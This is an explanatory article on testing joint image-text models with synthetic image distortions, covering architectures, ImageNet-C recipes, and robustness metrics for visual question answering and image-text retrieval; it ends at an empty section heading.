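# How Synthetic Image Distortions Test Joint Image-Text Models on Visual Question Answering and Retrieval

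## Joint image-text models and the two tasks

A joint image-text model is a neural network trained on images paired with text, usually photographs with their captions, so that it can relate the two. This general training is called pre-training. Developers then apply the model to particular tasks, often after a shorter round of training on each one, called fine-tuning. Two of the most common tasks are visual question answering (VQA), or answering a question about an image, and image-text retrieval, or finding the caption for an image or the image for a caption.

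The standard benchmarks for such tasks use only clean photographs, as Li, Gan and Liu (2020) pointed out in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*. Distortion tests fill that gap by applying a programmed change, such as blur or noise, to the benchmark's images while leaving the questions and captions unchanged. The tester records how far the model's score falls from its score on the undistorted images (the clean score). The meaning of a given drop depends on how the model takes in the image and how much of the score it could have earned without any image.

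### Training objectives

Most models learn from some mix of three objectives: contrastive matching, image-text matching, and the prediction of masked or whole text.

In contrastive matching, the network computes one vector for each image and one for each caption in a batch of N pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N wrong pairings. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained this way on 400 million pairs from the internet. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each training step included more than a billion wrong pairings.

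In image-text matching, the network takes an image and a text together and predicts whether they match. The mismatched pairs used in training can be random or close to matching. In *Align before Fuse*, Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) picked wrong captions that their model, ALBEF, already scored as similar to the image.

Masked-text prediction hides about 15% of the words in a caption, and the network predicts them from the remaining words and the image. Generative models predict the whole text. Radford and colleagues tried caption prediction first but gave it up because their captioning network learned to recognise object classes at a third of the speed of a simpler network that predicted only which words occur in the caption.

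These objectives depend on the image to different degrees. Matching a caption to one of 32,768 photographs requires the photographs, but a hidden word can often be guessed from the words around it. Kim, Son and Kim (2021), in *ViLT*, give the example of "giraffe", which their software splits into "gi", "raf" and "fe". If training hides only "raf", the network can restore it from the other two pieces without using the picture, so they hid whole words. The same shortcut exists in VQA, where a model can rely on the language prior, meaning what the question and general knowledge suggest about the answer without the image.

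Models also differ in how much their training exposed them to altered images, so a distortion test is less familiar to some than to others. CLIP's developers altered images only by taking random square crops. ALBEF's training used RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen edits to each image, but left out the colour edits because captions often mention colours. TCL, introduced by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2022) in *Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning*, goes furthest because one of its objectives pulls together the vectors of two randomly altered views of the same image.

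### Where the image enters

In the early pre-trained transformers, an object detector processed the image first. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence of vectors and lets each one draw on the others. *ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) uses the detector Faster R-CNN, which keeps the 10 to 36 boxes with the highest confidence scores and passes on a feature vector and position for each. *UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses the same detector but puts regions and words into a single transformer, whereas ViLBERT runs two streams that exchange information at certain layers.

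In both models, distortion first affects the detector. It may change a box's vector, shift the box, or push the confidence score below the threshold, in which case the transformer receives no vector for that object. The detector is normally frozen while the rest of the model trains, so image-text training cannot make it more tolerant of blur. Developers also tend to compute the region features once and store them, as Kim and colleagues note, so a tester has to rerun the detector on every distorted copy.

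ViLT processes image patches and words in the same transformer, without a detector or a separate image encoder (the part of a model that turns pixels into vectors). It resizes the image so that the shorter edge is 384 pixels, cuts it into 32 × 32 pixel squares, and multiplies the 3,072 colour values of each square by the same learned matrix to produce a patch vector. A distorted pixel in the resized image initially changes only the vector of its own patch, but from the first transformer layer onward, that change mixes with the other patches and the text.

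CLIP uses separate encoders to turn images and text into vectors in a shared space, and compares them only through a single similarity score. Distorting an image therefore shifts the image's vector but leaves the caption's vector unchanged. This design suits retrieval but does much worse on tasks that require reasoning about a sentence and an image together. When Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier on CLIP's vectors for NLVR2, a true-or-false reasoning task, it reached 50.99% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

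ALBEF combines the two approaches. A 12-layer image encoder and a 6-layer text encoder work separately, and six fusion layers then let the text features draw on the image features. TCL and BLIP, a 2022 model that can also write captions, use the same design. In all three models, an image distortion passes through the whole image encoder before the text is involved, then affects both the contrastive similarity and every fusion layer.

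Current systems are mostly generative vision-language models, in which an image encoder feeds a language model that writes the answer. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, uses the language model Vicuna. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a more elaborate design. Its image encoder, SigLIP-2, produces a grid of features, and a small network merges each 2 × 2 block into one visual token, a vector in the format that the language model uses for pieces of words. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack. A distortion in the image still affects the encoder first, but its effects then reach the language model through both the visual tokens and the features from the intermediate levels.

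Those routes are not equally important, and their relative importance cannot be inferred from the architecture. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, fed different versions of one image to the main input and to the later layers. On a synthetic task about stripes, blurring the image at every entry lowered the scores of the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL by 50 percentage points each. Restoring clean features only at the later layers recovered 48 of those points in the larger model and 8 in the smaller one. Not all models use DeepStack. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) says that the model's developers tested it and left it out because they judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation.

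Published distortion tests cover these families unevenly. For retrieval, *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP, ViLT, ALBEF, TCL and BLIP. For VQA, *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) tested ViLT, BLIP, VLE, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and PNP, a chain in which BLIP captions the image and a separate question-answering model produces the answer. Only ViLT and BLIP appear in both studies, so comparing the two tasks across these studies partly means comparing different models.

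### Visual question answering

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set up visual question answering in its usual form in *VQA*. They took photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and paid online workers to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but any person looking at the picture could answer easily. Ten other workers then answered each question in a word or a short phrase.

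Most distortion studies use the second version of this dataset, VQAv2, which Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Making the V in VQA Matter* because models were doing well on the first version by guessing. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one where the question still applied but had a different answer. VQAv2 therefore pairs most questions with two similar images that have different answers. It contains about 1.1 million image-question pairs, with about 443,000 for training, 214,000 for validation and 453,000 for testing. The balancing is incomplete because workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the original questions, and in about 9% of cases the most common answer for the new image was the same as for the original.

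The accuracy of an answer depends on how many of the ten people gave it:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the official evaluation code puts answers in lower case, turns number words into digits and drops articles before comparing them. It also averages the formula's result over the ten possible groups of nine people, which lowers some scores slightly. If three people gave the model's answer, seven of the ten groups include all three and yield 1, while the other three groups include only two and yield 2/3, so the average is 0.9.

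| People out of ten who gave the model's answer | Formula alone | Averaged over groups of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 30% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 90% |
| 4 or more | 100% | 100% |

Suppose that ten people answered the question "How many slices of pizza are there?" from the original dataset, and seven typed "8", two typed "7" and one typed "6". A model that outputs "eight" scores 100%. If blur hides the cut between two slices and the model's answer changes to "7", its score for this question drops to 60%, not to zero. A fall in VQA accuracy can therefore understate how many answers have changed. A score of 100% is also well above human performance. Because people disagree with one another, human answers scored only 83.30% on the first version of the dataset, even with the image in view.

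Models also differ in how they produce an answer. ViLBERT chooses from a fixed list of 3,129 answers, while a generative model can write any answer. Under exact matching, a correct but wordier answer such as "eight slices" scores zero unless at least one of the ten human annotators gave the same answer.

### Image-text retrieval

The two usual datasets are COCO and Flickr30K, which both have five captions for each photograph. Flickr30K has 31,000 photographs from the website Flickr, and its standard test uses 1,000 of them and their 5,000 captions.

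The model scores every candidate against the query and sorts them. Recall@K is the share of queries for which a correct match is among the first K results. Studies usually report it for K = 1, 5 and 10 in both directions, from image to text and from text to image. RSUM adds up the six percentages, so its maximum is 600. (Some papers sum one direction only, with a maximum of 300.)

One COCO caption reads "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples." Used as a query, it should retrieve the photograph it describes. If the model ranks that photograph fourth, behind other pictures of fruit in bowls, the query counts as a miss for Recall@1 and a hit for Recall@5 and Recall@10. If noise then obscures the strainer's holes and the photograph drops to twelfth, the query counts as a miss for all three metrics. A drop from fourth to fifth would not have changed any of the three.

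In image-to-text retrieval, the model compares one distorted image with clean captions. In text-to-image retrieval, it compares a caption with a gallery in which every image is distorted, including the wrong candidates.

The model's design determines how it computes the scores. For the Flickr30K test, CLIP encodes 1,000 images and 5,000 captions once each and compares the resulting vectors. ViLT has no separate vectors to compare, so it needs a full pass through the network for each of the five million possible pairs.

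### What remains without the image

The answers to many VQA questions can often be guessed without looking at the image. Goyal and colleagues found that in the first version of the dataset, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is correct for 39% of those that begin "How many". The workers who wrote the questions could see the images and rarely asked about things that were absent, so answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%. VQAv2 weakened these patterns, but a model given only the question still scored 44.26% on it.

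A model gets no such help in retrieval. If a tester replaces all 1,000 images in a gallery with the same grey square, every candidate gets the same score for a caption query and the order is arbitrary. The one correct image then has a 0.1% chance of ranking first, a 0.5% chance of ranking in the first five and a 1% chance of ranking in the first ten, which are the chance levels for Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10.

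In the other direction, each grey square produces the same ranking of the 5,000 captions. The first caption belongs to one image, so exactly one query in 1,000 succeeds at K = 1. The first five captions belong to at most five images, and the first ten to at most ten, so recall again cannot exceed 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, however much the network has learned about language. The RSUM for both directions together is at most about 3.2 out of 600.

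The same percentage drop in score can therefore mean different things for the two tasks. Suppose heavy blur reduces a VQA model's accuracy from 75% to 45% and a retrieval model's RSUM from 500 to 300. Each has lost 40% of its clean score, but the VQA model may be scoring little better than it could from the question alone, while the retrieval model is still far above what it could reach without the images.

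## What counts as a synthetic distortion

A synthetic distortion is a change that a program makes to an image's pixels without using any information about the model under test. The change should also leave the right answer the same, because a drop in score counts against a model only if the original answer is still right for the altered image.

A reader can confirm from the code that a distortion does not depend on the model. The code is not enough to determine whether the answer stays the same, because that also depends on the picture, the question and the strength of the change.

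### The ImageNet-C set

Most of the distortions in use come from ImageNet-C, a test set for image classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 distortions, at five severities each, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection labelled by object. This gives 75 altered versions of each photograph.

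| Family | Distortions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing towards an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice crystals on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, stretching of small regions, an enlarged low-resolution image, lossy compression |

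Several of the distortions use random numbers, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on the 15 test distortions, because a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supplied four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the set lacks occlusions, translations and rotations.

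Studies of joint image-text models have each used a different selection of these 19 distortions. Qiu and colleagues used the 15 originals, speckle noise and a "stylize" distortion that repaints the photograph in the style of another picture. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, used all 19 and added a blank image. Ishmam and colleagues report results for 14 distortions, which include three of the spare ones but not frosted glass, motion blur, frost or fog. Each study's average over distortions therefore covers a different list.

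### Four recipes

The parameters below apply to images more than 64 pixels wide. They come from yamle, a software package with code adapted from the original ImageNet-C repository.

| Severity | Gaussian noise: standard deviation | Zoom blur: largest enlargement (approximate) | Glass blur: blur width, swap distance, passes | JPEG: quality setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.10 | 0.7, 1, 2 | 25 |
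| 2 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 0.9, 2, 1 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 1.0, 2, 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.24 | 1.1, 3, 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.30 | 1.5, 4, 2 | 7 |

**Gaussian noise.** The program rescales the colour values from 0–255 to 0–1. It then adds a separate random number to each of the three colour values of every pixel. These numbers are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the standard deviation in the table. The program sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1, then scales the values back to 0–255.

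On the 0–255 scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about 20 at level 1 and 97 at level 5. It obscures fine detail first. At level 5, a thin cable 30 steps darker than the sky behind it is hard to find. Large areas remain much easier to recognize because the noise mostly cancels out when a network averages over many pixels. Over a 32 × 32 square, the size of one ViLT patch, the standard deviation of the average is only about 3 at level 5. Averaging doesn't remove the bias caused by clipping pixel values to the valid range, however. Noise can only brighten a black area, whose average rises to about 39 at level 5, and can only darken a white one, so the picture loses contrast.

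**Zoom blur.** The program enlarges the picture around its centre by a series of factors, crops each copy back to the original size, and averages the copies with the original. At level 5 there are 11 factors, from 1.00 to 1.30 in steps of 0.03. The blur increases with distance from the centre. A point 150 pixels from the centre has copies at 154.5 pixels, 159 pixels, and so on out to 195, while the copies of a point 10 pixels from the centre reach only 13 pixels from it.

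This distortion obscures where things were in the image, except near the centre. Each pixel farther out becomes a mixture of content from different places, and a sharp edge becomes a row of faint ones. An object in the middle of the frame keeps most of its shape, so how much a VQA score falls depends partly on where photographers place the things people ask about.

**Glass blur** applies a slight Gaussian blur, then swaps pixels with randomly chosen neighbours, up to the distance in the table. After one or more passes, it blurs the image again. The swaps keep the colours in each small neighbourhood roughly the same but scramble their positions. Outlines turn ragged and letters break up, while the layout of the scene hardly changes.

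JPEG compression distorts an image by saving it as a JPEG file at a low quality setting and reopening it. The format divides the image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Lower quality means coarser rounding, especially of the finest patterns. Texture disappears, smooth gradients break into steps, and the borders of the blocks begin to show, but objects stay in place.

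### Severity

The five severity levels are hand-picked presets with no common unit. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted them to range from "negligible to pulverizing". Within a single distortion, the parameters do not always increase together. From level 1 to level 2 of glass blur, the swap distance doubles, but the number of passes drops from two to one.

The same level also corresponds to different settings for images of different sizes. In yamle's code, level 1 of JPEG compression, the mildest, is quality 80 for images up to 32 pixels wide and quality 25 for large ones. For 64-pixel images, quality 25 is level 5, the harshest.

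All large images share a single preset, even though most blur widths are fixed numbers of pixels. Defocus blur at level 5 spreads each point over a disk about 21 pixels wide, which is about 9% of the width of a 224-pixel image but only about 3% of a 640-pixel one. The order of distorting and shrinking matters for the same reason. If a tester distorts a large photograph and the model then shrinks it, the shrinking averages away some of the noise and narrows the blur. If the tester shrinks the photograph first, the model gets the distortion at full strength.

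Qiu and colleagues tried to show that different distortions degrade images equally when set to the same level. They compared clean and distorted images with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images, and LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance that is 0 for identical images. They concluded that all the distortions reduced image quality equally, so differences in how much the models' performance dropped must come from the nature of the distortion. Their figures support this only loosely. At level 1, SSIM was 0.58 for impulse noise and 0.78 for glass blur. Glass blur at level 3 also scored 0.58. At level 5, LPIPS was 0.99 for Gaussian noise and 0.69 for zoom blur.

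These measure how much the image is damaged, which does not necessarily predict how much a model's score drops. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) calls severity "an unreliable proxy for difficulty".

### Attacks, natural shifts and edited scenes

An adversarial perturbation is also a programmed change to the pixels, but its maker designs it to make a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich express the difference in two formulas. Let f be a classifier and x an image with the correct label y.

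average-case robustness = average over distortions c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

worst-case robustness = minimum over changes δ with ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

P is the probability of a correct answer on images from the dataset. C is the set of distortions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. The change δ adds a small number to every colour value, and its size, ‖δ‖ₚ, must stay below a limit b. Attackers usually look for a new δ for each image. For VQA, where the model also takes a question q and the correct answer is a, f(c(x), q) = a replaces f(c(x)) = y.

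The average measures how well a model handles ordinary bad photographs, and it can stay high even when a few rare changes make the model fail completely. The minimum measures how well the model performs against an opponent who searches for those changes. The ImageNet-C average is also cruder than the formula because it weights every distortion equally, so blur from frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression.

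A network can be robust to common distortions or to adversarial attacks without being robust to both. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* cites proofs that a network can resist random noise and remain open to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence other researchers had already broken, still made a small classifier change its answer about 41% less often on sequences of slightly altered images. A score from a distortion test is therefore poor evidence of how well a network resists attack.

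A natural shift arises when the test photographs come from a different source than the training photographs, such as another country, another camera or users who cannot see what they are photographing. These photographs are realistic, but each one differs from the training data in several ways at once and has no undistorted version for comparison. A synthetic distortion, which a program applies to an image, is somewhat less realistic but allows a controlled comparison because the scene and question stay the same.

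Semantic editing changes what the scene contains but still pairs each edited image with its clean original. *Towards Causal VQA* (2019) introduced two such test sets, IV-VQA and CV-VQA. For IV-VQA, a network removes an object that neither the question nor the answer mentions and fills the hole with generated background. The object can belong to any of 80 classes, and it must overlap by less than 10% with anything the question or answer mentions. The answer should stay the same. For CV-VQA, the network removes one of the objects that a "how many" question asks about, so the correct answer goes down by one.

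Li and colleagues ran UNITER on both sets. The smaller version changed its answer in 8.47% of the IV-VQA pairs, where the answer should have stayed the same. On CV-VQA, 40.67% of its answers were inconsistent with the edit, compared with 78.44% for the best earlier method. Some of the IV-VQA changes may be due to damaged pixels, because filling in the space left by a large object creates visible distortions. The main difference from blur or noise is that these edits must be chosen to suit the question. Blur and noise are applied to every image in the same way, which makes them easy to use on a whole dataset, but nothing prevents them from altering the detail a question depends on.

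### When the answer does not stay the same

Colour inversion is the clearest failure because it can change the correct answer without changing the label. It replaces each colour value r with 255 − r, so a yellow banana at (255, 225, 50) becomes (0, 30, 205), a strong blue. The label for "What colour is the banana?" is still "yellow", so a model that reads the image correctly and answers "blue" scores zero, while one that ignores the image and answers "yellow" from its language prior scores 100%.

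Ishmam and colleagues ran into this problem with greyscale images. When asked the colour of a tree in a greyscale picture, ViLT answered "green" and got full marks. They left greyscale out of their results because they had not relabelled the questions. They also report no results for colour inversion, although their software includes it.

Ishmam and colleagues kept saturation changes, which can leave a picture almost grey. In yamle's code, for example, level 2 of this distortion cuts the saturation to a tenth. In their results, average accuracy on questions that begin "What color is" was 59.7% under saturation changes and 75.8% under elastic warping. On questions that begin "Is this", saturation changes did slightly less harm than warping (83.3% against 81.1%). If Ishmam and colleagues used the same presets as yamle, models may have lost some points on colour questions for describing the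 altered picture correctly.

A vertical flip loses no information, since a second flip restores the image, but it can change the answer to a question. Suppose a photograph shows a cup on a pile of books. If the question is "What is at the top of the picture?", the flip changes the correct answer from "cup" to "books" or "table". If the question is "What is on top of the books?", most people would recognise that the photograph is upside down and still answer "cup". The flip is therefore a valid distortion for the second question but not the first, and for a short question such as "What is on top?", it is unclear whether the flip is valid.

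Blur can remove the information needed to answer a question without changing the true answer. If someone asks what is written on a small sign, for example, the blurred picture may no longer show it. Letters 12 pixels high become unreadable under a blur that spreads each point over 21 pixels. Ishmam and colleagues accept that strong distortions can make some questions unanswerable even for people, though they consider this rare. The best response would then be "unanswerable", but scoring against the original label would count it as wrong. A drop in accuracy on such questions measures the information lost from the image, and a better model could regain that accuracy only by guessing.

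The blank image that Chen and colleagues added is the extreme case. It sets every pixel to 255, which removes all visual information, and it has no severity levels. It meets the conditions on code and model, but nobody expects it to preserve the answer. It is best treated as a control for measuring the model's accuracy without an image.

One way to keep the correct answer unchanged is to distort only the parts of the picture that the question does not concern. *CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) includes such a test in its VQA suite. It generates questions from templates and uses hand-drawn boxes to locate the objects in each question. It then blurs the background outside these boxes at three strengths, covers it with a uniform colour or crops it away. If the question asks about something absent from the picture, the test leaves a randomly chosen object visible instead.

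LXMERT, a pre-trained transformer that takes its image features from an object detector, was the most accurate of the six models:

| Background | LXMERT accuracy | VisualBERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 53.8% |
| Light blur | 66.6% | 53.7% |
| Medium blur | 66.9% | 53.4% |
| Heavy blur | 67.1% | 53.4% |
| Covered | 66.3% | 53.3% |
| Cropped away | 61.8% | 52.5% |

LXMERT lost about three points to blur outside the objects in the question, but people's answers changed too, so the drop does not clearly show that the model relies on irrelevant background. Jimenez and colleagues gave a sample of the pairs to five online workers per question and took the majority answer. It was the same for both images in only 89.0% of the pairs, compared with 96.6% when only the question was rephrased. Background can help a person identify an object, and a box drawn around an object may cut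 off something useful. Because blurring only the background does not guarantee that the answer stays the same, 89% is a fairer yardstick for the models than 100%. By the same measure, LXMERT reached 78.6% and VisualBERT 83.8%, although consistency also gives credit for repeating a wrong answer.

### What the human check covers

Qiu and colleagues asked ten volunteers to judge whether distorted image-caption pairs could still count as pairs. Each volunteer looked at 5,000 pairs from COCO, one at a time, in which either the image or the caption was distorted. The volunteers accepted between 98.50% and 99.42% of the pairs, with an average of 99.00%.

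This is reasonable support for the retrieval labels, since it shows that the distorted photographs generally still fit their captions. It is weaker evidence that any single distortion preserves that fit. The data contained 85 kinds of distorted image (17 distortions at five levels) and 60 kinds of distorted text. If the sample was spread evenly over all 145, a distortion that ruined every picture at its highest level would have lowered the average by only 0.7 percentage points. Qiu and colleagues also don't mention including mismatched pairs, and without them a volunteer who accepted everything would have scored 100%. Retrieval also requires more than a matching caption, because the model has to rank the right photograph above thousands of others that may fit the caption almost as well.

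For VQA, the check establishes very little, because a caption gives only the gist of a scene, which people can still recognise through a great deal of blur. A badly blurred photograph can still match the caption "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples" when nobody could use it to answer "How many apples are there?" A proper check would show people the distorted image with the question and compare their answers with the ten original answers, separately for each distortion, level and type of question. Ishmam and colleagues considered relabelling their distorted images by hand and judged it accurate but too costly. With 14 distortions at five levels and ten answers for each distorted image, a sample of 1,000 questions would require 700,000 answers.

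## Turning a drop into a robustness score

Testing a model on 14 distortions at five severities produces 71 scores, including its score on undistorted images. A robustness score combines them into a single number. The choice of formula can change which of two models ranks higher, even when the test results are the same.

### Falls from the model's own clean score

The simplest measures compare a model's score on distorted images, s, with its clean score, s₀:

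absolute fall = s₀ − s

relative drop = (s₀ − s) / s₀

relative robustness = 1 − (s₀ − s) / s₀ = s / s₀

*VLM-RobustBench* scores robustness by the absolute drop in percentage points. Qiu and colleagues average the relative drop over distortions and severities to get the MultiModal Impact score (MMI). Chen and colleagues use relative robustness, but their main results cover only severity 5. An MMI of 15% and a relative robustness of 85% describe the same proportional loss, but in these two studies the second figure comes from more severely distorted images.

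All three measures reward a model for staying close to its own starting point, however low that is. A model that ignores the image loses nothing and gets a perfect result. Chen and colleagues ran into this with prompt tuning, which trains only a short sequence of vectors added to the input. Their two prompt-tuned models looked highly robust, but scored only 46.81% and 44.00% on clean VQAv2 images, against 66.75% for the fully fine-tuned model. The lower figure is about what Goyal and colleagues' model achieved from the question alone. Chen and colleagues struck out the robustness scores of such weak models, which is sensible but leaves the cut-off to judgement. (Some later measures correct for what a model can guess.)

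Even between two competent models, a smaller drop need not mean more correct answers. Ishmam and colleagues measured these accuracies on VQAv2:

| | ViLT | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 71.3% | 78.2% |
| Average accuracy under distortion | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| Absolute fall | 5.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Relative drop | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| Rise in error, relative to clean error | 20% | 33% |

ViLT is more robust by both the absolute fall and the relative drop, but BLIP is still 5.3 points more accurate after distortion, or about 850 more correct answers on the test's 16,000 questions. Qiu and colleagues consider the model with the smaller drop more robust even if the other scores higher on the distorted data. That is a reasonable definition of robustness, but for someone choosing between these two models for blurry photographs, BLIP is the better choice.

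The last row of the table shows how much the score depends on the denominator. ViLT's fall of 5.6 points is 7.9% of its accuracy but 20% of its error. Dividing by the error widens the gap between the models because BLIP makes fewer mistakes to begin with.

This study's "average under distortion" also includes the clean images, as a sixth severity level. Without them, the averages are about 64.6% for ViLT and 69.6% for BLIP, and the relative drops are about 9% and 11%. The order of the models stays the same, but a reader has to multiply the drops calculated with the clean images by 6/5 before comparing them with a study that averages only the five distorted levels.

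### The same rankings scored by Recall@1 and RSUM

In retrieval, the relative drop also depends on which score is used to calculate it. In *SPARC*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP without further training on Flickr30K image-to-text retrieval, averaging over the same 85 kinds of distorted image that Qiu and colleagues used. RSUM here covers only the image-to-text direction.

| | Clean | Distorted | Relative drop |
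|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 79.30 | 57.81 | 27% |
| Recall@5 + Recall@10 | 193.10 | 169.03 | 12% |
| RSUM | 272.40 | 226.84 | 17% |

The model's rankings are the same in every row. On clean images, Recall@5 and Recall@10 add up to 193.10 out of a possible 200, so nearly every query succeeds on both. A query whose best correct caption slips from first place to third loses its Recall@1 hit but keeps its hits at Recall@5 and Recall@10.

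The relative drop in RSUM is an average of the drops in its terms, weighted by their clean scores. Recall@1 supplies only 29% of the clean RSUM, although it accounts for 47% of the fall:

0.29 × 27% + 0.71 × 12.5% ≈ 17%

Recall@5 and Recall@10 start near their ceiling, so including them in RSUM makes the relative drop smaller than it is for Recall@1 alone. An MMI computed from RSUM is therefore not comparable with a relative drop in Recall@1. Failure rates show the opposite pattern, with a larger relative change at the higher cutoffs. Failures at K = 1 about double, from 20.7% to 42.2% of queries, while the average failure rate at K = 5 and K = 10 rises more than fourfold, from 3.5% to 15.5%.

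### Errors compared with a reference model

Mean corruption error, or mCE, uses no clean score at all. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it to allow for the fact that some distortions are harder than others. Let E be the error rate, s the severity and c the distortion. For each distortion, they add up the model's errors over the five severities and divide by the errors of a reference model:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(model, s, c) / Σₛ E(reference, s, c)

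The mCE is the average of these ratios over all distortions, usually written as a percentage. The reference model was AlexNet, an early image-classification network, so its mCE is 100 by definition. A model can have a low mCE because it resists distortion or because it is more accurate overall. ResNet-50, a newer network, had an mCE of 76.7, but its error on undistorted images was also much lower than AlexNet's (23.9% versus 43.5%).

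To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error of each model first:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(model, s, c) − E(model, clean)] / Σₛ [E(reference, s, c) − E(reference, clean)]

Robustness on this measure barely improved from AlexNet to ResNet, and may even have declined. Most of the improvement in mCE came from better recognition of clean images.

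BLIP has a lower mCE than ViLT whichever reference model a tester chooses, because its average error in Ishmam and colleagues' results is lower for all 14 distortions. There, mCE and the relative drop disagree because the models start from different clean scores. They can also disagree about models with the same clean score. Take two invented models, P and Q, which both score 80% on clean images:

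| | Model P | Model Q | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under brightness changes | 30% | 22% | 40% |
| Error under blur | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Average accuracy under distortion | 65% | 64% | 40% |
| Relative drop | 18.75% | 20% | |
| CE, brightness | 75 | 55 | 100 |
| CE, blur | 50 | 62.5 | 100 |
| mCE | 62.5 | 58.75 | 100 |

P has the smaller relative drop, but Q has the lower mCE. The reference model makes half as many errors under brightness changes as under blur, so each brightness error adds twice as much to the mCE as a blur error. With this weighting, Q's advantage under brightness changes outweighs its larger disadvantage under blur.

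The reference model sets the weight of each distortion in mCE, so changing it can change the ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, and this is true for adjusting the scale. But a baseline with 100% error on every distortion turns mCE into the plain average error, which is 35% for P and 36% for Q, so the order reverses again.

*VLM-RobustBench* uses the model with the lowest clean accuracy as the reference. The reference is Gemma-3-12B on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning, and Molmo2-8B on MMMU-Pro, a harder test with university-level questions. An mCE of 90 therefore means something different on each test. Adding a model with lower clean accuracy would change the reference and all the scores.

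### Worst-case drops and severe failures

An average can hide a large drop caused by a single distortion. *VLM-RobustBench* therefore also reports two measures of rare, large drops, calculated over 133 settings: 42 distortions at three severities each, and seven that are either on or off.

worst-case drop = largest absolute fall in any setting

severe-failure rate = share of settings in which the fall exceeds 10% of clean accuracy

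Unlike worst-case robustness to attacks, the worst-case drop covers only a fixed list of settings. These are results for four of the nine models in the main comparison on MMBench:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Worst-case drop | Severe-failure rate | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 29.4 points | 3.8% | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 26.3 points | 3.8% | 77.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 33.9 points | 4.5% | 78.2 |
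| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 29.4 points | 9.0% | 92.0 |

Molmo2-8B has the largest worst-case drop of all nine models, but only 6 of the 133 settings cause a severe failure. InternVL3.5-14B has a smaller worst-case drop but twice as many severe failures. A developer who controls how images are processed might prefer Molmo2-8B and avoid the one operation that harms it most. If the images could come from anywhere, the developer would also need to know how often each setting occurs.

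Both measures depend on the design of the test. Adding distortions can raise the worst-case drop but never lower it. The severe-failure threshold rises with clean accuracy. For Molmo2-8B, it is 8.8 points on MMBench, or about 77 of the 869 questions, but only 3.1 points on MMMU-Pro, or about 17 of 532. A small fluctuation can therefore count as a severe failure on MMMU-Pro, the harder test.

All the measures so far also use net changes in the score. If distortion turns 40 correct answers into wrong ones and 40 wrong answers into correct ones, the measured drop is zero. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found that mild distortion can even raise accuracy while making the model's probabilities for the answer options less reliable. Their alternative score considers whether confidence moves towards the correct answer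 and whether uncertainty changes in the appropriate direction. They also separate the questions a model originally got right from those it got wrong, and track each group. *VLM-RobustBench* includes a simpler check, which counts the answers that change from correct to wrong.

### The five parts of Visual Robustness Error

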